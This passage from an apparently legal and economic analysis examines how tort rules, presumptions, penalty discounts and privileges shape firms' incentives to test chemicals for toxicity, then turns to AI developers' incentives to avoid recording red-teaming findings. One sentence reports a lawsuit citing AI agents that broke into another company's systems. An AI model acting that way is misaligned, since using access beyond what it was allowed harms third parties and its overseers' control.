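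Many industrial chemicals also have no monopoly to extend. If five firms already sell a solvent, giving one of them exclusive rights would force out the other four. A patented new chemical is a better candidate for an extension. But if the firm in the worked example earned its 20 evenly over ten years, six extra months would be worth at most 1. The firm would need nearly two extra years to make testing worthwhile, and more if it discounted future profits.

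A fixed cash payment for testing would work for commodities and would not overpay for bestsellers. Paying 4 units, or $400,000, for each of the 2,800 chemicals in the High Production Volume Challenge would cost about $1.1 billion, roughly twice what industry expected to spend on the tests. Firms that put the chance of harm above 13 per cent would still refuse the money.

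## Legal presumptions against products that were not tested

A legal presumption against untested products puts the most pressure on firms that suspect a problem with their product, because they could owe the most in damages. A cash reward for testing appeals least to these firms. The presumption needs no public money, and no agency has to pick chemicals for testing in advance. Its main drawback is that firms would have to pay for some illnesses they did not cause.

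### Penalty defaults

The idea comes from contract law. Contracts rarely provide for every event, so courts fill the gaps with default rules, usually the terms most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party dislikes and can escape by revealing what it knows. They called this a penalty default. A standard example is *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), in which an English miller could not recover the profits he lost when a carrier was late in delivering his broken mill shaft. The rule gives customers who stand to lose an unusual amount a reason to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more.

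In 2006 Bradley Karkkainen, a scholar of environmental law, extended the idea to environmental regulation. Regulators often lack the facts they need to write a good rule, and the firms that could supply those facts have no reason to help. If a harsh rule applies until a firm produces the facts, the firm has a reason to produce them. The REACH ban on selling unregistered chemicals works this way. Under American tort law, by contrast, the victim bears the loss when nobody has tested a chemical.

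In Hadley v. Baxendale, a miller could not recover the profits he lost to a carrier's delay because he had not warned the carrier about them. He already knew what a delay would cost him and could have told the carrier for free. A chemical manufacturer has to pay for tests and may lose a profitable product because of the results, so the penalty must be much larger to make it test. The manufacturer also needs to know which tests will lift the penalty.

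### How Wagner's presumption would work

Wagner proposed a penalty of this kind in 1997 as a remedy for the incentive she had described. A plaintiff would have to show three things:

- The manufacturer did not carry out a minimum set of tests before selling the product, or did not make the results public.
- The plaintiff came into contact with the product through normal or foreseeable use.
- She suffered a serious harm that the product might have caused.

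The court would then presume that the product caused the harm. The third requirement is easy to meet, because the plaintiff only needs a link that is not biologically implausible, given what scientists know about the chemical. If nobody knows enough to estimate the risk from her exposure, any contact above a trivial amount would be enough.

The manufacturer could rebut the presumption by testing the product after the lawsuit began, or by pointing to harmless chemicals with similar structures. It could also blame another cause, such as smoking. But it would bear the burden of all the uncertainty, including the kind that no experiment can remove. A firm trying to prove that its solvent is harmless at low doses would face the same problem as the experimenter who needed six million rodents.

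A manufacturer that had run the minimum tests would face only the ordinary rules, under which the plaintiff must prove causation. A manufacturer that had run a comprehensive set of tests, published the results and found little risk would be immune from suit, even if later research showed that the product was harmful. To claim immunity, it would have to prove that its testing met the standard.

Firms would first have five to ten years to test the products they already sold, and plaintiffs could rely on the presumption only for exposures after this grace period. Firms could share the cost of a study or buy the right to use one, but could not cite a competitor's results for free. This would give competitors who would not pay for safety data under present law a reason to do so.

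### The effect on the firm's decision

In the worked example, suppose victims of an untested chemical have a 0.8 chance of recovering damages with the presumption, up from 0.05 without it. A firm then expects to pay 0.1 × 0.8 × 100 = 8 in damages and to earn 12 if it sells without testing. It can earn 16 by testing, so it tests.

Some people exposed to the chemical will fall ill for other reasons. About four in ten Americans get cancer at some point in their lives. If a chemical gives cancer to ten of the 1,000 workers who handle it, roughly 400 others will get cancer anyway, and the presumption could help many of them sue. The fourth column of the table assumes that the firm expects to pay 10 for illnesses the chemical did not cause.

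| Chance of harm | Sell untested, present law | Sell untested, presumption | Sell untested, presumption and unrelated claims | Test first | Better for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19.95 | 19.2 | 9.2 | 17.8 | Sell untested |
| 10% | 19.5 | 12 | 2 | 16 | Test |
| 50% | 17.5 | −20 | −30 | 8 | Test |

Without the unrelated claims, the firm makes the right choice in every row. It tests whenever it puts the chance of harm above 3.3 per cent, and a test benefits society whenever that chance is above 2.5 per cent. Under present law, the more a firm suspects that its product is harmful, the more it gains by not testing, and the presumption reverses this.

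Unrelated claims strengthen the incentive to test but make it match the test's value to society less closely. They lead a firm with an almost certainly harmless chemical to pay for a test that is not worth its cost. When the chance of harm is 10 per cent, the test is worth 8 to society, but the firm would pay up to 6 for it without the unrelated claims and up to 16 with them. This waste is small if the required test is cheap, but large if courts expect millions of dollars' worth of research.

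Delay weakens the incentive to test. If the firm pays damages after twenty years and discounts the future at 5 per cent a year, expected damages of 8 shrink to about 3 in present value. The firm would earn 17 by selling the product untested, so it would not test. For cancers that take decades to appear, the presumption might encourage testing only because some unrelated claims would also succeed.

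### What the minimum test would reveal

These figures assume that the firm can escape the presumption only by running a test that shows whether the chemical is harmful. Wagner proposed requiring much less. Until a panel of scientists drew up a list, she would have accepted one laboratory test for mutations in *Salmonella* bacteria, which cost $2,000 to $4,000 at the time. At that price, screening some 36,000 untested chemicals would have cost a little over $100 million.

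A positive result in this test correctly predicts cancer in rodents more than 80 per cent of the time, but the test may miss over half of the chemicals that cause it. It also cannot detect damage to the nervous system or to an unborn child. Wagner wanted to add tests for these harms once scientists had developed cheap ones.

At EPA's current price of $7,600, the test would cost the firm in the example less than 0.1. After running it, the firm would face only the ordinary rules, under which victims might recover damages 5 per cent of the time. The firm would expect to earn about 19.4, so it would buy the cheap test and skip the informative one.

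A bad test result might not change the firm's plans either. Suppose that the test detects half of all harmful chemicals, and that 89 per cent of its alarms were correct in a sample where half the chemicals were harmful. If only one chemical in ten is harmful, about half of the alarms will be false. After an alarm, the firm would keep selling unless victims had about a 40 per cent chance of winning damages. Wagner accepts that courts would seldom award damages on such weak evidence, and that market pressure would have to prompt follow-up tests. She considered requiring firms to keep testing until the results were clear, but thought that a rule with such heavy penalties had to be simple enough that nobody could misunderstand it.

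The cheap test would still be useful, because its result would be public and could give EPA grounds to require further tests. A presumption and a regulator's power to order tests would therefore work better together than either would alone.

The offer of immunity would probably persuade few chemical companies to do more testing. Wagner modeled comprehensive testing on the requirements for pesticides and drugs, which she thought could cost up to 100,000 times as much as the minimum test. In the example, a firm that has run the minimum test expects to pay 0.5 in damages, so immunity is worth at most $50,000 to it. She concedes that comprehensive testing would be too expensive for all but the riskiest industries and those already required by law to do it.

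### Berger's broader rule

Margaret Berger went further in *Eliminating General Causation* (1997). Plaintiffs in toxic tort cases normally have to prove both that a substance can cause their type of illness (general causation) and that it caused their own (specific causation). Berger proposed dropping the first requirement. Under her proposal, as the legal scholar Pierce describes it in *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998), a plaintiff could recover by proving exposure, an illness that the substance might have caused, and a negligent failure to test or to warn. The firm could avoid liability only by proving that the substance could not have caused the illness or that something else did.

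Berger let juries decide case by case how much testing was enough, while Wagner wanted a fixed national list. Courts have often held that even the tests the FDA requires for a new drug are only a minimum, so under Berger's rule a firm could never be sure that it had done enough. Wagner's rule would give firms that certainty but let them do very little testing.

Berger and Aaron Twerski later proposed a narrower remedy for drugs. Patients who could not prove that a drug had injured them would be able to recover damages because the manufacturer had deprived them of an informed choice about taking it. Bernstein (2005), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'*, criticises the proposal, which drew on the litigation over Bendectin. The remedy would at least compensate patients for a loss they had actually suffered, whether or not the drug made them ill. But it suits drugs better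 than industrial chemicals, because workers and neighbours can seldom choose whether to be exposed.

### Destroyed evidence and evidence that never existed

Courts already draw conclusions from missing evidence in some cases. If a company shreds a document that it had a duty to keep for a lawsuit, the judge may tell the jury to infer that the document would have hurt the company's case. Courts rarely allow the same inference when a company never created the evidence. This difference discourages testing, because only a company that has run a study has results it must keep.

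The distinction makes sense because someone who destroys a document usually knows what it contains, so destroying it suggests that it was damaging. By contrast, under present law the firm in the worked example gains by not testing, whether it thinks the chance of harm is 1 per cent or 50 per cent. If almost every firm skips the test, a missing study is almost no evidence about a particular chemical. The main argument for presuming harm is therefore that it gives firms an incentive to test. If most firms did test, a missing study would be stronger evidence of harm.

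Allan Kanner, whose work Wagner cites, suggested that courts could shift the burden of proof or tell the jury to draw an adverse inference from a failure to test. The inference is weaker than a shifted burden because the jury may decline to draw it. It also helps only plaintiffs whose cases reach a jury, and many plaintiffs without scientific evidence lose before then.

The closest precedents involve firms that broke a specific safety rule. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard. A county inspector had warned the hotel three times that it was violating the safety code. Nobody saw how the two died, so their family could not prove that a lifeguard would have saved them. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

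The Missouri court in *Elam v. Alcolac* reasoned similarly when it excused the gaps in the neighbours' proof. Alcolac had agreed with the state to put monitors on its chimneys but never did. Its managers called its waste incinerator a "hundred percent failure" but kept using it for over two more years.

Both cases support Wagner's principle, but neither goes as far as her rule. The hotel had to provide a lifeguard and Alcolac had to monitor its releases, but no statute required most chemical manufacturers to test. Courts have recognised a general duty to test, but it does not specify which tests. The hotel case also involved a known hazard, since water can drown people, whereas nobody knows whether an untested chemical can cause the plaintiff's illness at all.

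### California's Proposition 65

Proposition 65, a statute that California voters passed in 1986, shifts part of the burden of proof to businesses. The state now lists about 900 chemicals that cause cancer or reproductive harm. A business that exposes people to a listed chemical must warn them unless it can show that the exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, that means no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime. The state or a private citizen can sue a business that gives no warning, and penalties run up to $2,500 a day for each violation.

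Once California lists a chemical, uncertainty counts against the seller. A company can avoid the warning by demonstrating a safe level, which gives it a reason to pay for research or support the state's efforts to set one. But California lists a chemical only after someone has found evidence of harm, so the law puts no pressure on the makers of untested chemicals. It even gives them another reason not to test, because a bad result could lead to a listing.

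A business can also easily avoid the penalty by posting a warning, without learning anything about the risk. In the worked example, the firm would run a voluntary test only if the warning cost it more than 3.5 in lost sales. Warnings are now so common in California that many customers probably ignore them.

### Liability for harmless products

Pierce argues that Wagner's and Berger's proposals would both do more harm than the rule they would replace. He imagines Tom, a cancer patient who has drunk orange juice and coffee every morning for ten years. Both drinks contain natural chemicals that cause cancer in rodents. By a common measure that compares human exposure with the dose that affects rodents, each is twenty times as hazardous as Alar, a pesticide that had caused public alarm. Tom could sue the sellers of both drinks, along with thousands of other firms whose products contain untested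 chemicals. Because Americans received 1.3 million cancer diagnoses a year at the time, Pierce feared more than a million such lawsuits annually.

A similar case arose under Proposition 65 in 2018, when a Los Angeles judge ruled that Starbucks and other coffee sellers had failed to prove that acrylamide, a listed chemical that forms during roasting, posed no significant risk in coffee. State regulators exempted coffee from the warning requirement the following year. The sellers had been unable to meet the burden of proof for a product that is probably harmless, though only a warning and civil penalties were at stake.

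Pierce's example weakens Wagner's proposal less than Berger's. Wagner suggested that lawmakers could start with the products TSCA covers, which would leave out food and drink. A firm that ran the minimum test would also no longer face the presumption. As more firms ran the test, a plaintiff like Tom would have fewer untested products to blame, and the remaining firms would face a larger share of the claims. But firms that sold untested products could still face claims from people those products had not harmed.

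Estimates of the cost of Wagner's rule differ by a factor of tens of thousands. Wagner put it at about $100 million. Pierce put it at about half the cost of Berger's rule, which he estimated at roughly $9 trillion, the annual output of the United States at the time. He reached the $9 trillion by multiplying about 39,000 untested chemicals by $231 million, an estimate of the cost of developing and testing a new drug. He expected about half the products to fail the bacterial test, and he assumed that juries would demand at least the FDA's tests from every firm whose product failed. Even on that assumption, his figure is too high, because the $231 million includes basic research and drugs that never reached the market.

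Pierce's prediction about juries is more plausible than his total. Under Wagner's rule, a firm that had no reason to suspect its product could lose because it had skipped a test, while the ordinary rules would favor a firm that knew of a bad result and ignored it. Pierce thought judges and juries would find this absurd and extend the presumption to the second firm. Juries have punished firms for poor testing before. If they did so under Wagner's rule, the minimum test would no longer protect a firm whose product failed it, and the firm could not know how much more testing would be enough. The rule could then lead to more useful research than Wagner expected, but nobody could predict the cost.

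### Firms that cannot pay

A presumption deters only firms that can pay enough in damages. In the example, the firm would owe 100 if its chemical proved harmful and every victim recovered damages. If it can pay only 20 before it goes bankrupt, it expects to lose 1.6 in damages by selling the chemical untested, which leaves an expected profit of 18.4. Testing becomes the better choice only if the firm can pay at least 50, or two and a half times its profit from the chemical. A company could also limit its liability by putting each risky product into a small subsidiary.

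To deal with this, Berger would have made managers, directors and shareholders personally liable without limit. That would make firms much more careful, but an investor with a few shares cannot supervise a testing programme, and unlimited liability might deter people from investing in chemicals.

Wagner worried more about the opposite problem, that the presumption might bankrupt firms that had merely been negligent. Besides the grace period, she suggested capping damages at, for example, ten thousand times the firm's unjust gain. If a firm saved $3,000 by skipping the bacterial test, the cap would be $30 million (300 in the units of the example), which is high enough to preserve the incentive to test.

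### Defining adequate tests and checking them

Wagner agreed with her critics that courts could not work out for themselves which tests were adequate. She thought Congress could settle the list of tests most clearly, and that until it did, judges could borrow from agency regulations and reports by the National Academy of Sciences. Pierce called the idea of an official list a promising start. But lawmakers drawing up such a list face the same choice the EU faced with REACH, between a short list that misses hazards and a long one that costs small producers more than their products earn. Wagner suggested hardship grants for small firms.

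A fixed list also encourages firms to run tests just to complete it, much as some companies in Europe submit poor dossiers to get a registration number. A court can check that the listed tests were done far more easily than it can judge whether a laboratory chose an insensitive strain of rat. To limit such bias, Wagner proposed detailed protocols, government certification of independent laboratories, and criminal penalties for fraud. She argued that even badly policed testing would be better than the present lack of data. That is probably true of the minimum test, because if a firm cheats on it, its victims are only back under the ordinary rules. Her argument is less convincing for comprehensive testing, because a biased set of studies could give a harmful product permanent immunity.

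### Adoption and the knowledge remedy

No American jurisdiction appears to have adopted Wagner's presumption or Berger's rule. Sanders, Faigman and colleagues state in *Differential Etiology* that the plaintiff in every toxic-tort case must prove both general and specific causation. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* defends the courts for keeping to this requirement and criticises the ways plaintiffs try to get around it.

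Courts have eased plaintiffs' burden of proof on other questions. When a manufacturer gave no adequate warning, some states presume that the injured person would have followed one. Montana's Supreme Court rejected that presumption in 1993, partly because a manufacturer is no better placed than the plaintiff to prove what the plaintiff would have done. That reasoning would favour a presumption against untested chemicals, because a manufacturer is much better placed than the plaintiff to test its own chemical.

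Wagner foresaw reasons that courts and legislatures might not act. A court cannot set a grace period for future cases, although it can signal that it intends to change the rule. Judges also worry about attracting a flood of lawsuits. Legislators hear more from manufacturers, who are well organised, than from people who do not yet know they will fall ill.

In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2023) argues that tort law should make large companies investigate widespread harms they may be causing, as well as disclose what they already know. She builds on *The Knowledge Remedy*, in which Alexandra Lahav examines remedies that make a defendant pay for research. Lahav's main example is the litigation over C8, a chemical that DuPont used. The lawyer Robert Bilott negotiated an agreement under which DuPont paid for neutral studies of the chemical's effects. The studies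 linked C8 to some types of cancer and not to others, and people with the linked diseases could then use the studies to prove general causation.

This approach leads to fewer mistakes than a presumption, because the research is done before anyone is compensated for illness and can clear a harmless product. But the research comes after people have been exposed, and somebody must first have enough evidence to bring a case. Schachtman Law's *The Knowledge Remedy Proposal* objects that one epidemiological study rarely settles causation and that drugs already undergo extensive testing. The first objection is sound, so the research may take years, but the second does not apply to most industrial chemicals.

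The prospect of such an order could also persuade a firm to test before it sells. Suppose an order would make the firm in the example pay 2 for a study, and the study would raise its victims' chance of recovering damages to 0.8. The firm would test in advance if it thought the chance of an order was above about 37 per cent. Studies of exposed people usually cost far more than 2, which would lower the threshold, but few chemicals have led to a lawsuit like the one over C8.

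## Privileges and safe harbours for firms that test and report

A presumption against untested products makes it more expensive for a firm not to test. Lawmakers can instead use three kinds of protection to reduce what a firm loses by testing or by reporting the results.

| Protection | What the firm gives | What the firm gets |
|---|---|---|
| Evidentiary privilege | It runs a test or reviews its own conduct | Opponents cannot use the findings as evidence, and often cannot see them |
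| Reduced penalty | It reports a violation and corrects it | The regulator charges a smaller fine, but victims can still sue |
| Safe harbour | It meets a stated testing standard | Victims cannot sue, or can recover less |

Wagner's offer of immunity to firms that test comprehensively is a safe harbour. EPA offered reduced penalties in its main attempt to get companies to hand over unreported chemical studies.

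### A privilege in the worked example

Suppose nobody could use a test result against the firm. Victims of a harmful chemical would then recover damages 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the firm had tested. After a bad result the firm would keep selling, because it would earn 20 and expect to pay 5. Testing would yield 20 − 0.5 − 2 = 17.5, more than the 16 it yields without a privilege but less than the 19.5 from not testing. The privilege removes the penalty for knowing about a harm, but the test still costs 2 and brings the firm nothing.

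| Choice and protection | Harmful chemical | Firm | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | Stays on sale | 19.5 | 10 |
| Test, no protection | Leaves the market | 16 | 16 |
| Test, result secret from everyone | Stays on sale | 17.5 | 8 |
| Test, result barred from court but EPA sees it and stops sales | Leaves the market | 16 | 16 |
| Test, immunity whatever the result | Stays on sale | 18 | 8 |

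The fourth row shows why a privilege can't easily solve the problem. When a test result is bad, the firm most fears losing its profit on the harmful chemical. Any rule that takes the chemical off the market ends that profit, even if no jury ever sees the result. Keeping the result secret preserves the profit, but society then pays for a test that doesn't benefit it.

If the firm were immune from liability whatever the test result, it would choose to test only if victims of untested chemicals recovered damages more than 20 per cent of the time. Immunity only for chemicals that pass would add nothing in the example, because the test never errs, so a chemical that passes does no harm. In practice, it would protect the firm from mistaken claims.

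A privilege can change the firm's decision to test if the firm also wants the result for its own purposes. Suppose the test helps the firm choose between two formulations or design its factory's ventilation, and this is worth *v* whatever the result. The firm tests if *v* is above 3.5 without a privilege, or above 2 with one. A privilege also matters more for cheap tests. If a $7,600 test were as accurate as the one in the example, a firm with a privilege would lose less than 0.1 by running it, so even a slight benefit to its design work would justify the test.

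A privilege would also reduce the reward needed to get firms to test. A firm that puts the chance of harm at 50 per cent would need a reward above 9.5 to run the test without a privilege, or above 2 with a complete one. But taxpayers would then be paying for results that neither they nor EPA could act on.

### EPA's amnesty for unreported studies

By 1991 EPA had found that some companies were explaining away serious results, such as tumours in animals, instead of reporting them under section 8(e) of TSCA. Companies complained that EPA had changed its reading of the law, and that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their old files. EPA denied the first charge but offered a one-time amnesty to deal with the second. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) sets out what a company had to do:

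- search its files and send EPA every study it should already have reported
- pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to $1 million in total
- accept that each late study was a violation, and give up its right to a hearing
- let EPA count these violations against it if it broke section 8(e) again

In return, EPA gave up all other civil and administrative claims over the late reporting of those studies. The discount was very large, since the law then allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day, and reporting an animal study a year late could in theory cost a company more than $9 million.

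The cap favoured companies with the most to report. A company reached it at 167 unreported animal studies and could submit any more for free. This was unfair to companies that had reported on time, but it made sense if EPA mainly wanted the data.

Each company decided which studies were reportable. If it left one out and EPA later disagreed, the ordinary penalties applied, so a company that was unsure had good reason to report the study and pay the $6,000. The agreement settled only EPA's claims and did not stop injured people from suing. But a company could ask EPA to keep a chemical's identity confidential. The public copy of the study would then give only a generic name, which would have made it hard for a victim to use.

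The first deadline for sending in studies was 29 October 1991. EPA moved it to 28 February 1992 and offered extensions to companies with large archives (EPA 1991). Companies eventually sent in thousands of late reports, and several paid the full $1 million.

The amnesty led companies to submit studies they had already paid for, as the High Production Volume Challenge did later, but it offered nothing to companies that had never tested. The size of the response also suggests that the asbestos manufacturers were not unusual in testing and then withholding the results.

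### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont settled its violations under the amnesty in October 1996 but still did not report some of its most important findings about PFOA (also known as C8), a chemical it had used since 1951 at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 the company had studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. Later in the 1980s it found PFOA in local tap water at levels above its own guideline of one part per billion.

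EPA learned of both findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents through the C8 litigation. A complete privilege for test results could have kept the documents from him, and so from EPA.

EPA filed complaints against DuPont in July and December 2004. A year later the agency's head of enforcement asked its appeals board to approve a settlement (Nakayama, 2005, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*). DuPont would pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend another $6.25 million on projects, including $5 million on studies of whether nine of its products break down into PFOA. DuPont admitted no liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

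The settlement covered eight alleged violations, but the penalty depended mostly on the 1981 study. EPA (2005) calculated what it might have won for that study under different legal rulings:

| Ruling | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Full daily penalty from June 1981 to March 2001 | $183.8 million |
| Full daily penalty, but only for the five years before the complaint | $16.6 million |
| One-thirtieth of the daily penalty for the whole period | $6.1 million |

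The lowest rate would apply if DuPont's silence had not directly disrupted EPA's work on the risks. DuPont argued that the study only confirmed animal data it had already submitted. No judge had ever awarded the full daily penalty under section 8(e), and DuPont could argue that EPA had sued too late to collect anything. Given these legal risks, $10.25 million was a reasonable settlement, although it was less than 6 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

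The amnesty had weakened EPA's case over the tap water. Between 1991 and 1996 EPA had issued so many notices, letters and waivers about the programme that it was unclear what companies still had to report about contamination. The judge wrote that she had "great difficulty making sense" of how the documents fitted together. DuPont claimed that EPA had waived its right to penalties, and EPA agreed to count only the years from 1992 to 1996, which reduced the maximum penalty for that violation to about $1 million.

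A reduced penalty works best when the penalty is a company's main fear. Under the amnesty, DuPont would probably have paid a fine of at most $15,000 for the 1981 study, so the fine probably did not keep it from reporting. DuPont may have believed that it had no duty to report, or it may have feared lawsuits and regulation, which the amnesty did nothing to prevent.

According to EPA, industry sent in significantly more reports of risk after the first complaint against DuPont, but the agency gave no figures. EPA also used information from the settlement in later orders about drinking water near the plant, according to its page on the case.

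### Reduced penalties and disclosure

EPA offers a permanent discount on penalties under its audit policy, which it adopted in 1995 and revised in 2000. A company that finds a violation through its own audit, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid the part of the penalty that reflects the violation's seriousness. EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by complying late. The policy does not cover repeated violations or those that cause serious harm.

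Early results were modest. EPA's *Audit Policy Update* (1996) reported that 53 companies had disclosed violations under the interim and final versions of its audit policy. EPA had settled with 13 of them and waived the penalties entirely for 12. Wagner reports that by January 2002, 1,500 organisations had disclosed violations at 6,065 facilities.

More than 83 per cent of the settlements concerned two laws with clear reporting duties. In one settlement, ten telecommunications companies disclosed about 600 violations, such as failing to tell local emergency planners about hazardous chemicals. They paid $128,772, and EPA waived or proposed to waive more than $4.2 million. Wagner estimates that disclosure cost them a little over $250,000, including the cost of correcting the violations. Disclosure was therefore worthwhile if they thought their chance of getting caught was above about 6 per cent.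 By the same calculation, a company that would have to spend $1 million to disclose and correct a violation would need to think the chance was above about 24 per cent.

Wagner infers that companies disclose violations that are cheap to fix and easy for inspectors to find, and don't disclose the rest. The figures are consistent with this, but paperwork violations may just be the most common kind. The totals also don't show how many of these violations companies would have found, or EPA would have caught, without the policy.

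Comparisons between facilities provide better evidence. A 2008 study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel combined disclosures under the audit policy with enforcement data. Facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity for what they disclosed. The study measured disclosure, so it does not show that companies audited more. In a 1995 survey by the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, half of the companies said they would audit more if EPA reduced penalties for violations they found and corrected. But companies have an interest in giving that answer.

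A case in EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results* also shows the importance of enforcement. After EPA charged Hewlett-Packard with TSCA violations in 1998, the company paid $112,750 and agreed to audit its other facilities, with its total liability from the audit capped at $600,000. The audit produced nine section 8(e) reports, and Hewlett-Packard paid the full $600,000. EPA thought each of the nine could have led to a million-dollar case without the cap.

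The audit also revealed many failures to notify EPA of exports, most of which EPA could not penalise under its own guidelines. EPA then changed the guidelines, and the chemical industry's trade association asked for a joint effort to deal with such violations. Companies disclosed more than 10,000 of them, evidently because the threat of penalties made leniency attractive. For companies without such an agreement, EPA's *Interim Consolidated Enforcement Response and Penalty Policy* (2025) now guides the penalties it seeks under TSCA.

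None of these programmes would change the decision of the firm in the worked example. Selling an untested chemical is usually legal under TSCA, so the firm has no violation to disclose and no penalty to reduce.

### State audit privileges

Many states went further than EPA. By the early 2000s, more than twenty had passed laws to encourage companies to audit their own environmental compliance. Some only reduce penalties. Colorado's law presumes that a company owes no penalty if it discloses and corrects a violation within a reasonable time. Other states make the audit report privileged, so that people suing the company, and in some cases the state government, cannot use it.

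EPA opposed the broader laws and threatened to bring its own cases against companies that states had excused, so a company could not be sure that a state privilege or immunity would protect it from the federal government. Companies that disclosed violations could also face toxic tort claims, shareholder suits and trouble with government contracts.

According to Wagner, companies have tried to use these laws to withhold information from local residents about toxic releases into air and groundwater, and at least one succeeded. Her source is Senate committee testimony by EPA's head of enforcement. The residents were among those who most needed the information, since they could not enter the plant to take their own samples. One case does not show how often this happens, and secrecy makes other cases hard to find.

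The legal scholar David Dana objected to immunity for a different reason. A company that pays little for violations it finds itself may spend less on preventing violations. This objection matters less for toxicity tests, which a company can run before it sells anything.

### Self-critical analysis and hospital safety reports

Companies have also asked judges to create a privilege that no statute provides. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington refused to let a patient's family see the minutes of meetings where hospital staff had reviewed their own work. The court thought doctors would stop speaking frankly if lawyers could read what they said. Companies later claimed a general privilege for "self-critical analysis", and in 1994 a federal court in Florida accepted a limited version for a company's review of its past pollution.

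Most courts have been reluctant to extend the idea. In 1990 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to create a similar privilege for universities' confidential reviews of professors. Two years later, in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises*, the Ninth Circuit let an injured seaman see records of routine safety reviews his employer had carried out before his accident. The court said companies already have good reasons to carry out such reviews, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions.

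That reasoning is sound for a ship but much weaker for an untested chemical, because its victims can seldom prove causation. There may therefore still be a case for protecting toxicity tests. But courts that accept the privilege generally protect opinions and recommendations and let the other side obtain the underlying facts. A count of tumours in rats is a fact, so even a sympathetic court would probably order the company to hand it over.

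Congress created a stronger protection for health care in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. Hospitals and doctors can voluntarily report errors and near misses to patient safety organisations, which look for patterns and recommend improvements. With limited exceptions, nobody can use the reports and analyses as evidence. The privilege does not cover a patient's medical records or other information that exists separately from the reporting system. Courts have disagreed about what falls outside the privilege, and in 2017 Florida's Supreme Court held that the Act did not protect incident reports that hospitals had to keep under state law.

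This arrangement suits hospitals better than it would chemical makers. An injured patient knows which hospital treated her, can get her records, and can hire a doctor to explain what went wrong. The hospital can often fix the problem cheaply, for example by storing two similar-looking drugs on different shelves, and keep treating patients. A person with cancer may have no evidence against a chemical except the manufacturer's own test, and the manufacturer may have no remedy except to stop selling the chemical.

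### Concealed evidence and evidence that nobody creates

Prosecutors object that a privilege lets a company record proof of a violation in an audit report and then withhold it. Even if the same facts exist elsewhere, investigators may have to prove that they did not learn them from the report. Victims have a stronger objection to a privilege for toxicity tests, because a company could keep selling a product it knew was harmful while the people it injured would lose in court because they could not obtain the test results.

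Supporters reply that a privilege takes nothing from prosecutors or victims if the company would not have run the test without it, because the evidence would not exist. That is true for such a company, but a privilege also protects companies that would have tested anyway.

In the worked example, suppose that firms get some benefit *v* from a test for their own design work, and that society values this benefit equally. If the privilege keeps results secret, firms with *v* between 2 and 3.5 start testing, and society gains at most 1.5 from each. Firms with *v* above 3.5 would have tested without the privilege and withdrawn the chemical if it proved harmful. With the privilege they keep selling it either way, and society loses 8 for each firm that makes this change. For society to gain overall, the privilege would therefore have to bring in more than five new testers for every firm that would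 have tested anyway.

The balance improves if companies can make their products safer cheaply, because they may then act on a secret result. Lawmakers can also limit the secrecy. Some state laws on the voluntary cleanup of contaminated land keep a company's reports confidential unless the professional who reviews the cleanup finds a danger to public health or the environment. A similar exception for toxicity tests would remove the protection in the very cases that worry companies. A narrower privilege could cover scientists' internal criticism and suggestions but not their data. Companies might then discuss their results more frankly, but they would have little extra reason to run the tests.

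## Whether AI developers have reason to avoid testing

Lawyers already advise AI developers on how to keep test results out of court. Much of the advice concerns red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Careful red teaming produces extensive records, according to Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. An opponent in a lawsuit could use those records to show that the company knew of a flaw and did too little about it, so companies have a reason not to write their findings down.

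The three lawyers suggest putting some tests under the direction of outside counsel, so that attorney-client privilege protects the reports. After a data breach, the retailer Target ran one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers, and a court treated the second as privileged. A company can lose the privilege by giving a regulator even a summary, so the lawyers think it safest to disclose nothing, or as little as possible. When they wrote, however, no court had ruled on whether privilege covers red teaming of AI. Privilege never covers the underlying facts, so opposing lawyers can still question employees about what the model did.

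### Findings as evidence of knowledge

Other writers expect AI developers to face the same "penalty for knowledge" that Wagner described for chemicals. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that developers have a perverse incentive to suppress documentation of dangers. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to cyber insurance, where companies and insurers have buried the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, and says there is no reason to think AI will be different. The law firm CMS explains in *Legal Issues on Red Teaming in Artificial Intelligence* that, in Europe, what a developer learns from red teaming may affect whether its product is legally defective.

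Recent lawsuits give this view some support. OpenAI banned a user's ChatGPT account for discussing gun violence but did not alert the authorities, although some of its safety staff urged it to. Eight months later the user opened fire at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims and their families sued, citing the company's practice of identifying dangerous users as proof that it knew its product was dangerous (Mother Jones, *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over a range of alleged harms. They quoted the company's admissions about AI agents that had broken into another company's systems (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

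In November, four non-profit groups asked a California court for an injunction against five developers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the developers' own statements about their technology, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly".

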